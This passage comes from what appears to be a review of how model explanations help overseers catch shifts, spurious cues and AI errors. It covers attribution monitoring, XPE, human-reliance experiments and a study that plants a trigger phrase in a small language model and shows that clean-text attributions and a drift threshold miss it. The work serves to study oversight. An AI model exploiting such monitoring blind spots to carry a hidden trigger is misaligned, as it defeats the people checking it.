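Some changes in inputs are also hard to detect by checking one feature at a time. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 artificial cases with two unrelated features and another 50,000 with a correlation of 0.2 between the features. Separate tests on each feature found no difference, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The attributions differed with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷, because the model's predictions depended on the product of the two features. P-values this small are largely due to the number of cases and indicate little about how much the change matters.

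Monitoring the predictions has a different weakness, because changes in the inputs can cancel out. Suppose a model adds two features, the first ranging from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and the two then swap ranges. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the first feature's average attribution rises from 0 to 1 and the second's falls from 0 to −1. If the true answer is still the sum of the two features, the model remains accurate, so the attributions reveal a real but harmless change in the inputs.

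Mougan and colleagues compared several kinds of detector on artificial data, with these results:

| What the overseer monitors | Detects a changed correlation | Ignores an unused feature | Points to the right features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs, one at a time | No | No | No |
| Inputs, jointly | Yes | No | No |
| Predictions | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model's uncertainty | Partly | Yes | Yes |

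The attribution detector also responded to smaller changes in correlation than the detector that used predictions. But the team designed the test cases to illustrate the method's advantages, so it is unsurprising that the detector in the top row succeeded in every case.

To test their method on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 US census data from California to predict whether a person's journey to work took more than 20 minutes. They then applied it to 2018 data from California and elsewhere. The detector measured the smallest difference from the reference cases in California and the largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status was the feature that had changed most. This is probably because the census gives people born in Puerto Rico and other US territories their own citizenship code. The AUC does not show whether the model predicted journeys badly in Puerto Rico,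 which an overseer would need to find out next. Mougan and colleagues state that their method does not predict a loss of performance.

Commercial tools encourage overseers to read more into changed attributions. Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI both offer attribution monitoring and present such changes as a sign of possible degradation, according to Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*.

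### Which change does the damage

Several newer methods try to link a shift to its effect on performance. If outcomes are available for both periods, the overseer can separate the effect of a change in the mix of cases from the effect of a change in outcomes for the same kinds of case. Suppose a model is wrong for 4% of younger patients and 12% of older ones. The older group then grows from 30% to 60% of admissions, and a change in the disease raises the error rate for older patients to 18%. The overall error rate rises from 6.4% to 12.4%. With the new age mix and the old error rates, it would have been 8.8%, so the change in mix accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the rise and the change in the disease accounts for the other 3.6.

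This split depends on the order of the steps. If the error rates change first and the age mix second, the disease accounts for 1.8 points and the mix for 4.2. Economists have long used splits of this kind to study gaps between groups. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) makes a similar split, then divides each part among individual variables. It also estimates the uncertainty of each share, which helps an overseer avoid investigating a difference that arose by chance in a small sample.

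Decker and colleagues try to find the harmful feature without new outcomes, which is harder. Their method, XPE, pairs each new case with a similar case from before the shift, minimizing the total distance across all pairs. It assumes that both cases in a pair have the same correct answer. XPE then replaces some of the new case's feature values with those of the earlier case, reruns the model and records how the estimated error changes. It repeats this for many combinations of features and averages the results with the Shapley rule to assign each feature a share of the change in error.

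The team tested XPE on four sets of images with simulated camera problems, such as fog, spatter and changed brightness. Because they had created the problems, they could restore parts of an image and measure how much the model improved. The correlation between XPE's shares and the measured improvement ranged from 0.25 to 0.82 across the datasets and problems. They also compared each image's attributions before and after the shift, which is close to what attribution monitoring does. For this comparison, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.32, and none exceeded 0.08 on chest X-rays. A large change in a feature's attribution was therefore a poor guide to whether the change in that feature had harmed performance.

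Acting on XPE's explanations did not always fix the model. In a further test, the researchers removed the 5% of each image that XPE rated most responsible for the problem and retrained the model. This left 20% of the performance loss on pictures of clothing but 96% on chest X-rays. A hospital that acted on the explanation would have gained almost nothing, perhaps because the removed regions also contained information necessary for accurate predictions.

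XPE exposed a gap in training data better than the methods it was compared with. The team trained a model to recognise spoken digits using only men's voices, then tested it on men, a mixed group and women. As the proportion of women rose, XPE attributed more of the drop in performance to the frequencies that distinguish male from female voices. The methods based on ordinary attributions did not reflect this change.

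All of this assumes that a case and its partner have the same correct answer. That is reasonable for a dirty lens, since dirt doesn't change what a picture shows. Decker and colleagues prove that if the outcome probabilities of partners differ by at most ε, the estimated average loss is off by at most 2ε, where loss ranges from 0 to 1. In the earlier example of a treatment that cut older patients' risk from 20% to 10%, ε would be 0.1, so the estimate could be off by as much as 0.2. An overseer without outcomes can't tell how large ε is.

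A change in a model's average prediction is easier to explain than a change in its accuracy, because the explanation requires no outcomes and no such assumption. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) attributes a change in the average prediction to changes in the size of subgroups defined by a decision tree, such as the share of loan applicants who have jobs or of employed applicants who have low incomes. For more complex models, the method also reports how much of the change in the average prediction these subgroup changes leave unexplained.

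In one example, a forest of 100 decision trees predicted a rate of malignant breast tumours that was 25 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for those reported in that month. The subgroups from some trees left as much as 31% of the drop unexplained, while those from the best tree left 0.4%. According to the best tree, most of the drop came from an increase in the share of samples that scored low on one feature of the cell nucleus.

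A tool like this would have been useful to the hospitals whose sepsis alerts rose in 2020. It could have estimated how much of the rise in the average score came from the loss of elective patients and how much from, say, a larger share of patients with fever. Staff would still have had to work out whether the alerts were correct.

### A change that leaves every attribution the same

The model's attributions did not change when the new treatment halved older patients' risk, and attributions can stay the same even when concept drift makes a model useless. For example, suppose a model has a single input x, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts 2x and the correct answer is 2x, so it is always right. Then the correct answer becomes −2x, while the distribution of x stays the same.

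The attribution for each case is the coefficient multiplied by the distance from the average, 2(x − 0) = 2x. The model and the distribution of inputs haven't changed, so the old and new attributions have the same distribution, and the explanation-shift detector can't distinguish them better than chance. XPE matches the new cases to similar old ones, gives them the old answers and detects no damage. But the error on each case has gone from 0 to 2x − (−2x) = 4x. Because the average of x² is 1, the mean squared error has risen from 0 to 16 × 1 = 16.

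Attributing the loss would reveal the problem, but calculating the loss requires the correct answers. Without the input, the model would predict the average, 0, and its mean squared error would be 4 both before and after the flip. Before the flip, the input lowers the error from 4 to 0, so its average share is −4. Afterwards, the input raises the error from 4 to 16, so its average share is +12.

The 2023 paper states explicitly that the method cannot detect concept shift, but an earlier paper, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), may give a different impression. It presents an example in which attributions differ after the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, although the inputs and predictions look the same. The example compares two models, one trained on the old outcomes and the other on the new ones. A hospital with one fixed model has no second model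 to compare, and it would need the new outcomes to train one.

Concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs. A new disease, for example, brings in different patients as well as different outcomes, and an alarm that monitors attributions may go off because the patients have changed. That would still be a useful warning, but it is dangerous to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the model works.

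How long an overseer must wait for a reliable signal depends on the task. Lundberg and colleagues' example was favourable because a hospital knows the length of an operation the same day. A lender may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. For that lender, a plot of the model's loss describes borrowers approved several years ago.

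### Two models that pass the same tests

Outcomes are also limited to showing how a model performs on cases that have occurred. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (August 2026), Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis argue that checks on predictions can never certify a model's reasons. Their proof constructs two models and a feature that equals 0 in every test case. The first model gives this feature no weight and the second gives it a large weight. Because the weight is multiplied by 0, the models produce identical outputs on the test set and get identical results for accuracy, confidence or any other measure of those outputs. If the feature becomes 1 in use, the second model's predictions can go badly wrong. In the paper's simulation, accuracy in use was 0.82 for the first model and 0.41 for the second.

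Such a feature could be a sensor that stays silent until an emergency or a phrase that an attacker planted in the training data. The theorem applies to checks that use only the inputs, outcomes and outputs in the test data, not to monitors that see new cases once the model is in use. It proves that such a pair of models can exist, but not how common such pairs are. A second theorem extends the result to features that vary slightly in the test data, where the two models' test results also differ slightly.

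A customer who can reach a model only through a vendor's interface could still detect this kind of failure before use. If they set the unused feature to 1 and ran the model, they would see the difference at once, although, as with the watermark, somebody would have to suspect that feature first. Shakhovska and colleagues therefore go further than the proof supports when they conclude that such a customer cannot certify the model against this failure.

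The choice of explanation also matters. The theorem's explanation measures how sensitive the model is to each feature, which in a linear model is the feature's weight. The Shapley share in a linear model is the weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. If a feature is always 0, its share is 0 in every test case, whatever its weight. An overseer who relied on SHAP values for the test cases would therefore see no difference between the two models.

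The paper's own experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a similar result. The researchers planted a trigger phrase in a fifth of the training examples of one class. Adding the phrase to other texts then produced the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time. The model's predictions on clean texts showed nothing unusual. The attributions didn't either, because those texts did not contain the phrase.

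A simpler model's explanations did change under attack. The model predicted which Telegram messages about war would be widely forwarded, and the researchers planted a rare cue in a growing share of its training messages. The attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while accuracy on validation messages that also contained the cue improved from 0.73 to 0.89. A measure of how far the model's overall attributions had moved from their reference rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The paper elsewhere sets the acceptable limit for that measure at 0.20, so an overseer who applied the limit would have approved the model.

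The same measure changed little as the messages shifted from January to May. It rose mainly when the researchers trained the model on less data or removed some of its weights to save computing power. Checks on overall attributions may therefore be most useful when the model has changed, for example after retraining or a vendor's update, and less useful when only the environment has changed.

Shakhovska and colleagues also combined the attribution measure with measures of input drift and model uncertainty to decide which cases the model should decline to answer. None of the three measures requires new outcomes. The researchers tested the combination on the Telegram messages and on Reddit posts about climate, where the model predicted which posts would be popular. Both tests used later material than the model was trained on.

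| Share of cases the model answers | Error on Telegram | Error on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Explanations were only partly responsible for this. On Reddit, adding the attribution measure to the prediction-based measures raised the share of variation in error they accounted for from 57% to 67%. It helped less on Telegram. The sorting was also rough. Of 1,000 Reddit posts, the model would have got 320 wrong. If it answered only the 700 that seemed safest and left the other 300 to people, it would still get about 189 wrong.

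## Finding a fault that nobody knew to look for

Overseers can test for a watermark or a planted phrase once they suspect it, so explanations would be more valuable if they also led overseers to suspect it. Often the fault is that the model relies on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not reliably linked to that answer. Two medical cases suggest that explanations can sometimes reveal such a cue.

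### Asthma as a protective factor

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight. But another model, which learned readable rules, had a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

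The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home too.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 of these patients to build an interpretable model. It adds up a contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

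risk score = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Doctors can look at each contribution as a graph and redraw it if it is wrong. The model had 56 graphs and an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than that of any other model in the comparison. It had learned the asthma pattern again, but its graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, though they say this needs investigation.

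In this case the explanation did make its readers suspicious, because they already knew that lung disease is bad for someone with pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, people could question the asthma rule without medical training, but doctors were needed to explain it. Other graphs were harder to judge. For instance, the predicted risk jumped at age 86, and the researchers could not tell whether doctors treated patients over 85 differently or the jump was an artefact.

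Whether a pattern is a fault also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers but unsafe for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how patients fare with their usual care, while a doctor is deciding what care to give.

This kind of inspection is impractical for very large models, such as the same team's model of hospital readmissions, which had 4,456 terms. It also requires named features. An X-ray has none, so an overseer must work out what a highlighted area represents.

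### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that models trained in the same way lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers that show which side of the body is which. The researchers then trained another network to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. This network altered the lungs and often added or removed markers.

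To confirm that the markers mattered, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect a shortcut before they looked at any map. The positive images came from journal figures and websites and the negative ones from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources would predict the diagnosis. An earlier study had also found that a pneumonia model could use text on X-rays. DeGrave's team then used the maps to identify specific cues to test.

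The maps also helped with a problem that tests at other hospitals can miss. The models used differences in how patients were positioned, and these differences also predicted the diagnosis in the second dataset. A shortcut that works at both hospitals causes no drop in accuracy. But a map without a follow-up test doesn't establish that a model relies on a shortcut. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, maps highlighted heart-monitor wires and annotations, but the study said only that this was "possibly" a sign of reliance on shortcuts.

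### Cues that the researchers planted

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users find a fault they don't already know to look for. They used three image tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray and identifying dog breeds. For each task, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

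They then checked that the model relied on the cue by adding it to images that the model had not assigned to the chosen class and counting how often the model switched to that class. A model counted as reliant if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

The team tested four attribution methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, by measuring how similar pairs of maps looked. On their scale, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. For the hand X-rays, the four methods had these scores:

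| Maps compared | What a high score means | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model on images with the cue, against a map marking only the cue | The method finds a cue that is in view | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Reliant and sound models on images without the cue | The overseer gets no warning | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Reliant and sound models on images with the cue | The method gives false alarms | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

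The methods marked the tag fairly well when an image contained it, but they failed on blur even when it was present. They also marked tags for sound models, which did not rely on them. For dog breeds, a sound model's plain gradient map matched a map marking only the tag slightly better than the map from a model that relied on the tag, scoring 0.76 against 0.71.

The middle row is harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, so the maps from the reliant and sound models differed on ordinary images. But two sound models could also produce different maps, and an overseer usually has no second model for comparison.

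Concept-based explanations gave fewer false alarms. They revealed reliance on the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not on blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between sound models and models that relied on the tag, stripes or blur. The researchers also tried a method that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

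The third type of explanation ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. For an X-ray with a tag, the most influential images tended to have tags too, but an overseer still had to choose such an X-ray and notice the pattern. One common check measures how many of the most influential images belong to the same class as the test image. This share was higher for models that relied on the tag, so the check could falsely reassure an overseer.

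Two hundred people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Without a warning about possible cues, participants gave models that relied on such cues a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for concept-based explanations but stayed at 3 for the other two types.

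Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who had no warning. That is fair if the aim was to get them to reject the model. But when these participants saw heat maps or concepts, they rated sound models 4 and models that relied on a spurious signal 3, so the explanations may have given them a weak hint.

### When a sound model looks suspicious

More recent evidence makes the false alarms look worse. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 9,600 photographs. One group of networks learned from pictures with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second from pictures with a watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and a third from pictures without watermarks. The first group learned to use the watermark, and its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images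 where the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups, even for networks trained on images without it. Whether the test image had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in how strongly a method highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The researchers ignored whether each attribution was positive or negative, so maps that keep this distinction might do better.

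These results cast doubt on a well-known success from 2019, when an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. Clark and colleagues tested that method with the same settings, and it highlighted watermarks whether or not the network had learned to use them. The earlier model may well have relied on the watermark, but the attribution map was poor evidence of it. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) still calls the detection of shortcuts by attribution "well established", which is defensible only if detection includes a follow-up test.

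An invented example shows how much the follow-up test matters. Suppose 5% of models rely on tags, and a map highlights the tag for 90% of those models and 80% of the others. A highlighted tag then raises the probability of reliance from 5% to only 5.6%. Suppose also that swapping the tag changes the output for 90% of the models that rely on tags and 5% of the others. If the overseer swaps the tag and the output changes, the probability rises to about 52%. The map provided little evidence of the fault, but it may have helped the overseer choose which part of the image to swap.

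### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations than Adebayo and colleagues. They first showed a weakness in the earlier study's measures. For a simple task, they created two sets of artificial heat maps, one that revealed the cue whenever possible and one that was pure noise. The measure of whether heat maps fail to warn an overseer gave the two sets almost the same score, 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise.

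Cardozo and colleagues instead asked if a computer could tell from a model's explanations whether the model relied on a particular cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. An explanation method's score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

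The idea comes from information theory. An ideal classifier's average loss in bits would be 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers were too far from ideal for the team to estimate D from their loss, so the team used accuracy instead.

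They tested small squares, stripes and noise as cues in two sets of computer-generated images:

| Type of explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

For the three-dimensional shapes, heat maps almost always revealed when a network relied on the cue, even if the images lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. People could see nothing obviously wrong with those maps.

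The two studies are compatible because they gave the reader of the explanations very different help. Adebayo and colleagues' uninformed participants had no labelled examples of reliant and sound models, whereas Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which relied on the cue it later had to detect. The cue was therefore unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier. An overseer could use such a detector for hospital tags if somebody had already thought of tags and built models that relied on them to train it. A detector trained on squares and stripes would be much more useful if it could also recognise reliance on noise.

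### Grouping a model's errors

Overseers can also start from a model's mistakes, without an explanation of its reasoning. Software can represent each image as a list of numbers, group similar images and list the groups with many errors first. A person then looks for what the images in a group have in common. Nobody has to guess the fault beforehand, but the method needs images whose correct answers are known, and enough errors to group. If every X-ray in the test set has a tag that matches its diagnosis, reliance on the tag will cause no errors, so the method will not reveal it.

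Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested four such methods on models with known weak spots. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained models to detect whether a picture contained a square, but mislabeled certain combinations, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. The best method, their own PlaneSpot, found 88% of the weak spots, compared with 43% for the weakest method. Only 2% of the groups PlaneSpot returned were false discoveries.

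On real photographs, PlaneSpot found only 48% of the weak spots and the worst method found 9%, even though the researchers counted looser matches as successes. All four methods did worse when a model had several weak spots, and they had more trouble with narrow ones, such as elephants with people, than with broad ones, such as zebras.

The groups can mislead people too. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras that appear with people. A search for errors may return only the other 10%, and an overseer who sees that group may conclude that the model always fails on such pictures.

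*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people draw the right conclusion from groups of images. Fifteen computer science students looked at the groups and wrote 180 hypotheses about where an object-recognition model did badly. The researchers found enough matching images to test 136 of the hypotheses, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those images than on images of that object in general.

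| How the images were chosen | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino, another grouping method, did significantly better than randomly chosen errors. Groups that seemed to make sense were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted the student's description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two grouping methods. For 30% of the groups, the three students who saw them wrote three different hypotheses. An overseer should therefore test a hypothesis on new images before acting on it, and Johnson and colleagues suggest looking for images that contradict it.

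Software can group explanations in the same way. SpRAy, for example, clusters attribution maps from many images to check whether a model uses different strategies for different cases. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and when very few images broke the link between the cue and the answer. They also found that repairs based on explanations generally worked better than other repairs, but many methods of both kinds need someone to first label which images contain the cue.

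### Software that proposes suspicions

Several recent methods generate hypotheses before they look for errors. *HiBug2* (2025) generates visual attributes for the images, then searches for combinations on which a model fails. It also predicts weak groups that it has not seen, and accuracy on some of these fell by up to 64.6%. Such predictions are closer to what overseers need when conditions change, because they could test a kind of case before it arrives. However, the search depends on the software proposing the right attribute.

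For text, *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to suggest patterns that recur in the training examples but should not matter for the task. Each suggestion comes with a rule that a computer can check on any text, so the researchers can test whether the classifier depends on that pattern. The language model's general knowledge replaces the overseer's initial suspicion, though the model may overlook the same patterns the overseer would.

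Other methods look inside the model. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches an image model for concepts that the model relies on to recognise a class but that rarely occur with that class in an unbiased environment. People then don't need to inspect each explanation, but somebody must still decide what an unbiased environment looks like. If certain assumptions hold, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) can recover a spurious factor without any labels by using the changes that further training makes to a model's weights. In practice, a person who knows the subject still has to judge whether the factor is worth removing.

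Explanations are thus better at narrowing down a suspicion than at creating one, and an overseer needs a separate test to confirm it. They are most likely to create a suspicion when they show a named feature having an effect that contradicts what the reader already knows, as with asthma. In a changing environment, the reader may not have that knowledge. Doctors had long known that asthma was dangerous for pneumonia patients, but in early 2020 nobody knew as much about the risk factors for COVID-19, so a graph that got them wrong could have looked reasonable.

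## What people do with explanations when the AI is wrong

An overseer who receives an output and an explanation still has to decide whether to accept the output. Researchers have studied this decision in experiments with doctors, students and online workers, mostly using mistakes a system makes in ordinary use. Only a few experiments tested cases the system had not been built for, or a fault the participants had not been told about.

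### Measuring how well an overseer spots errors

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how readily the overseer objects. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of correct outputs the overseer flags. Overreliance is following a wrong output, which counts as a miss, and underreliance is rejecting a correct output, which counts as a false alarm.

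Suppose 10 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and an overseer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The overseer flags 8 of the 10 wrong outputs and 99 of the 990 correct ones. Only 8 of the 107 alarms are right, even though the overseer is fairly good at the task, because errors are so rare.

Two formulas summarise this performance:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.1) = −1.28. Here d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A d′ of 0 would mean the overseer flags wrong and correct outputs equally often. The response criterion, c, is 0.22, and a positive value means the overseer leans towards accepting outputs.

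An explanation can raise the overseer's sensitivity (d′), which helps them tell correct outputs from wrong ones, or it can shift only their response criterion (c), which makes them more or less trusting of every output. The overseer can make a mistake by missing an error or by raising a false alarm.

| What the overseer has | H | FA | d′ | c | Mistakes if 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong | Mistakes if 500 are wrong |
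|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 101 | 150 |
| An explanation that only raises trust | 65% | 4% | 2.1 | 0.7 | 43 | 195 |
| An explanation that improves discrimination | 90% | 4% | 3.0 | 0.2 | 41 | 70 |

When only 10 outputs are wrong, the two explanations seem about equally good, because both greatly reduce false alarms. But the explanation that only raises trust also leads the overseer to catch fewer of the 10 errors. If conditions change and half the outputs are wrong, the overseer does worse with it than with no explanation. An experiment that uses a reliable AI and measures only the accuracy of people's final decisions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

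The table's figures apply when new errors are as easy to recognise as old ones. If instead 90 more outputs go wrong in an unfamiliar way, and the overseer without an explanation recognises only 20% of them, that overseer flags 8 old errors, 18 new ones and 90 correct outputs. Alarms rise only from 107 to 116, while missed errors rise from 2 to 74.

### Explanations that make every answer more persuasive

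In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions and were rewarded for accuracy. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The students relied more on advice that came with an explanation, regardless of its quality.

If these two effects stayed the same as the AI's accuracy changed, the overall effect of explanations would be 4.3p − 4.6(1 − p) percentage points, where p is the probability that the AI is right. Explanations would add 3.4 points for an AI that is right 90% of the time, make no difference at about 52%, and subtract 1.9 points at 30%. A hospital that tested explanations on a reliable system would therefore see a benefit, but it would shrink and eventually reverse if the system became less accurate. Even while the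 overall effect was positive, explanations would make staff worse at catching the AI's errors, which is their job as overseers.

Language models produce a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with real chatbots. Some answers included supporting details, which made people more likely to accept them, whether or not the answers were correct. Such details are reasons to believe an answer and do not necessarily describe how the model arrived at it.

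People relied less on wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted each other than when the details were consistent or there was no explanation. A visibly inconsistent explanation can therefore expose an error. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this result is based on few examples, and an overseer who relied on contradictions would have had no warning about the other nine.

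Wrong advice can also affect the overseer's own perception. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming in a face matching task*, people compared faces with the help of an AI. When the AI's prediction was wrong, their response criterion usually shifted, and they became less able to tell matching faces from non-matching ones. This loss of sensitivity goes beyond trusting the AI a little too readily.

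Incorrect explanations may do harm that lasts after the advice stops. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), 160 people classified buildings by architectural style with no AI, with unexplained AI advice, or with advice and a correct or incorrect explanation. Incorrect explanations left people worse at the task when they later worked alone. Overseers need independent knowledge to recognise a bad explanation, and a run of plausible but wrong explanations can erode that knowledge, apart from any skill lost through months of disuse.

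People also reject good advice. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. An AI that was 86% accurate gave them advice after their first answer. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people without the AI. An explanation that raised their trust would have helped them, since the AI was much more accurate than they were.

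The right amount of trust therefore depends on how reliable the AI currently is, and people adjust their trust poorly even when they know this. In another experiment that Buijsman cites, Yin and colleagues told some participants that an AI was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with it 81% of the time and the second 75%. A warning that a system's accuracy has dropped may change an overseer's behaviour much less than it should.

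### A bias that the explanation revealed

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) is the most direct test of whether explanations expose a hidden fault in an AI system. Clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time.

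The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, half of them also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used. With a reasonably accurate model, participants' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

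For three of the patients, each clinician received predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, one model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant.

The heat maps did show the fault. In one case, the patient didn't have pneumonia, and the map highlighted bones outside the lungs because the model was responding to low bone density, a sign of age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. To avoid this mistake, they would have had to notice the odd highlights, work out that the model was responding to age, and conclude that its prediction was unreliable for this patient.

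Clinicians had some reason to ignore the highlights. Experiments with planted watermarks have shown that attribution maps can mark irrelevant areas even when the model doesn't rely on them, so a clinician who rejected every prediction with a strange heat map would raise many false alarms. The clinicians' non-significant gain from explanations doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But given this result, it is unsafe to count on clinicians to undo most of the harm from a hidden bias just because a heat map shows it.

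*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of whether doctors look at explanations when the advice is dangerous. In a simulated hospital room, 19 intensive-care physicians examined a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed them a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, with four kinds of explanation, and they could change their doses. The researchers had made some of the recommendations unsafe.

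The physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The physicians later rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings for each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

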